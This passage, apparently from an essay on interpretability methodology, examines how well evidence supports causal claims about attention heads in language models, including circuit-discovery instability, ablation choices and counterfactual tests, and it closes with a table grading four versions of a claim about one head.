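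In the intact model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. When the head works alone, it favours "Mary", probably because its queries and keys receive no input, so it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary". If this is right, the three connections produce the answer by a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

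Tests less extreme than setting nearly everything to zero also give more than one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues tried ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. ACDC returned different circuits when they changed only the arbitrary order in which it checked the heads within a layer. This happened even when removed connections carried values from another prompt instead of zeros. The circuits had about 353 connections on average, and all of them shared 174.

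Circuits with different connections can still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model repeats an earlier sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections that seemed specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

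Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. They advise running a search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. For a claim about one head, this at least guards against a head that the search selected by chance.

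The mechanism sometimes seems to change with the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit from one variant of a task was faithful to the other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested. The choice of replacement activation also matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

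### Can anyone verify a counterfactual about a head?

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This is surprising, because a transformer is a computer program that anyone can rerun with one head changed.

Their reason is that a true counterfactual requires inferring the hidden factors behind a run and holding them fixed. But a question about the logits on one known prompt leaves no such factors to infer, as their own example shows. In it, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in".

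The researcher can swap in the activations from the Colosseum prompt and read off the logits. If the swap covers the entire residual stream at that layer, we know in advance that the output will match the output for the Colosseum prompt, because the later layers have no other input. The pilot study's rules seem to allow for this, since they list swaps on one particular prompt as counterfactual evidence.

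Joshi and colleagues' argument is much stronger when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would still have preferred "Mary" if it had taken Mary to be the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads carry one signal about which name to avoid and another about which position to avoid. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model still preferred the right name on average after a swap that reversed only the name signal, but not after one that reversed the position signal or both signals.

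Each of these results correctly answers a question about activations. But we can't learn from the model which swap matches "taking Mary to be the repeated name", because that depends on what we mean by the phrase. Further experiments could show which signal the later heads rely on more, and that might make one reading more natural than the others, but the original question would still be imprecise.

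A counterfactual about a head's output on one prompt is among the easiest causal claims to check. For a counterfactual about what the model "knew" or "took to be true", researchers also need to justify how they translated the concept into vectors, and they rarely do.

### Does it matter if the method works?

One reply is that researchers don't need exact causal accounts. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, then judge methods by the results. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that an explanation may not need to be the only one that fits if it lets people predict and control a model.

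Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail in the cases that matter. They point to edits of a model's facts that stop working when the question is rephrased, and to classifiers that fail on new kinds of text.

The same has happened with attention heads. The heads that Li, Khargonekar and Shen selected with one pair of answer words accounted for much less of the effect with another pair, so the first result would have been a poor guide to controlling the model with the second pair.

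However, it took only a wider test to expose that failure, and a pragmatist would also want that test. Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict such failures. For an engineer deciding whether to disable a head, testing on the prompts that users will send is probably a better use of time than proving that an explanation is unique.

The pragmatic reply doesn't help when the question is what produced a particular output, because the causal account is then the goal. Lin and Liu similarly argue that researchers who see their work as engineering need to follow the rules for causal claims only if they make such claims.

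### Four versions of one claim

Huang ranks claims about heads on a five-step scale: correlation, decodability, an effect of intervening, a specific contribution, and a role in the mechanism. Huang claims only the third step, an effect of intervening, for the five copying heads in GPT-2 small, because the evidence that they affect copying in particular was weak.

"This head causes the model to say Mary" could belong almost anywhere on such a scale. With head 9.9 as the example, here are four more precise versions, from weakest to strongest:

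| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Association.** Over a stated set of IOI prompts, the model favours the right name more strongly when head 9.9 attends to it more. | Unaltered runs on many prompts, and a statistical correction if the researcher picked this head out of many |
| **Effect on one prompt.** On the prompt about Mary and John, replacing head 9.9's output at the last token with its output on a stated second prompt lowers the logit difference by a stated amount, with later components free to respond. | A normal run and an altered run, using code that changes only this head |
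| **Specific effect in general.** Over new IOI prompts, head 9.9 raises the logit difference on average, by more than comparable heads do, and it matters less for other tasks. | Several kinds of replacement, prompts that played no part in choosing the head, matched control heads, and control tasks that the model can do |
| **Mechanism.** Head 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary" by copying the name it attends to, and the results rule out the rival explanations considered. | Contrasts that change one property at a time, tests of what the head writes, path patching, experiments that freeze or remove other heads as well, and correct predictions about new kinds of prompt |

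The general claim needs far more evidence than the claim about one prompt. But it doesn't imply the claim about one prompt, because a head can have an effect on average and still do nothing on some prompts.

The word "say" also needs care. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5 without the head, the head's effect is 1, but the model prefers "Mary" with or without it. To claim that the model would otherwise have preferred "John", the researcher has to show that the difference falls below zero.
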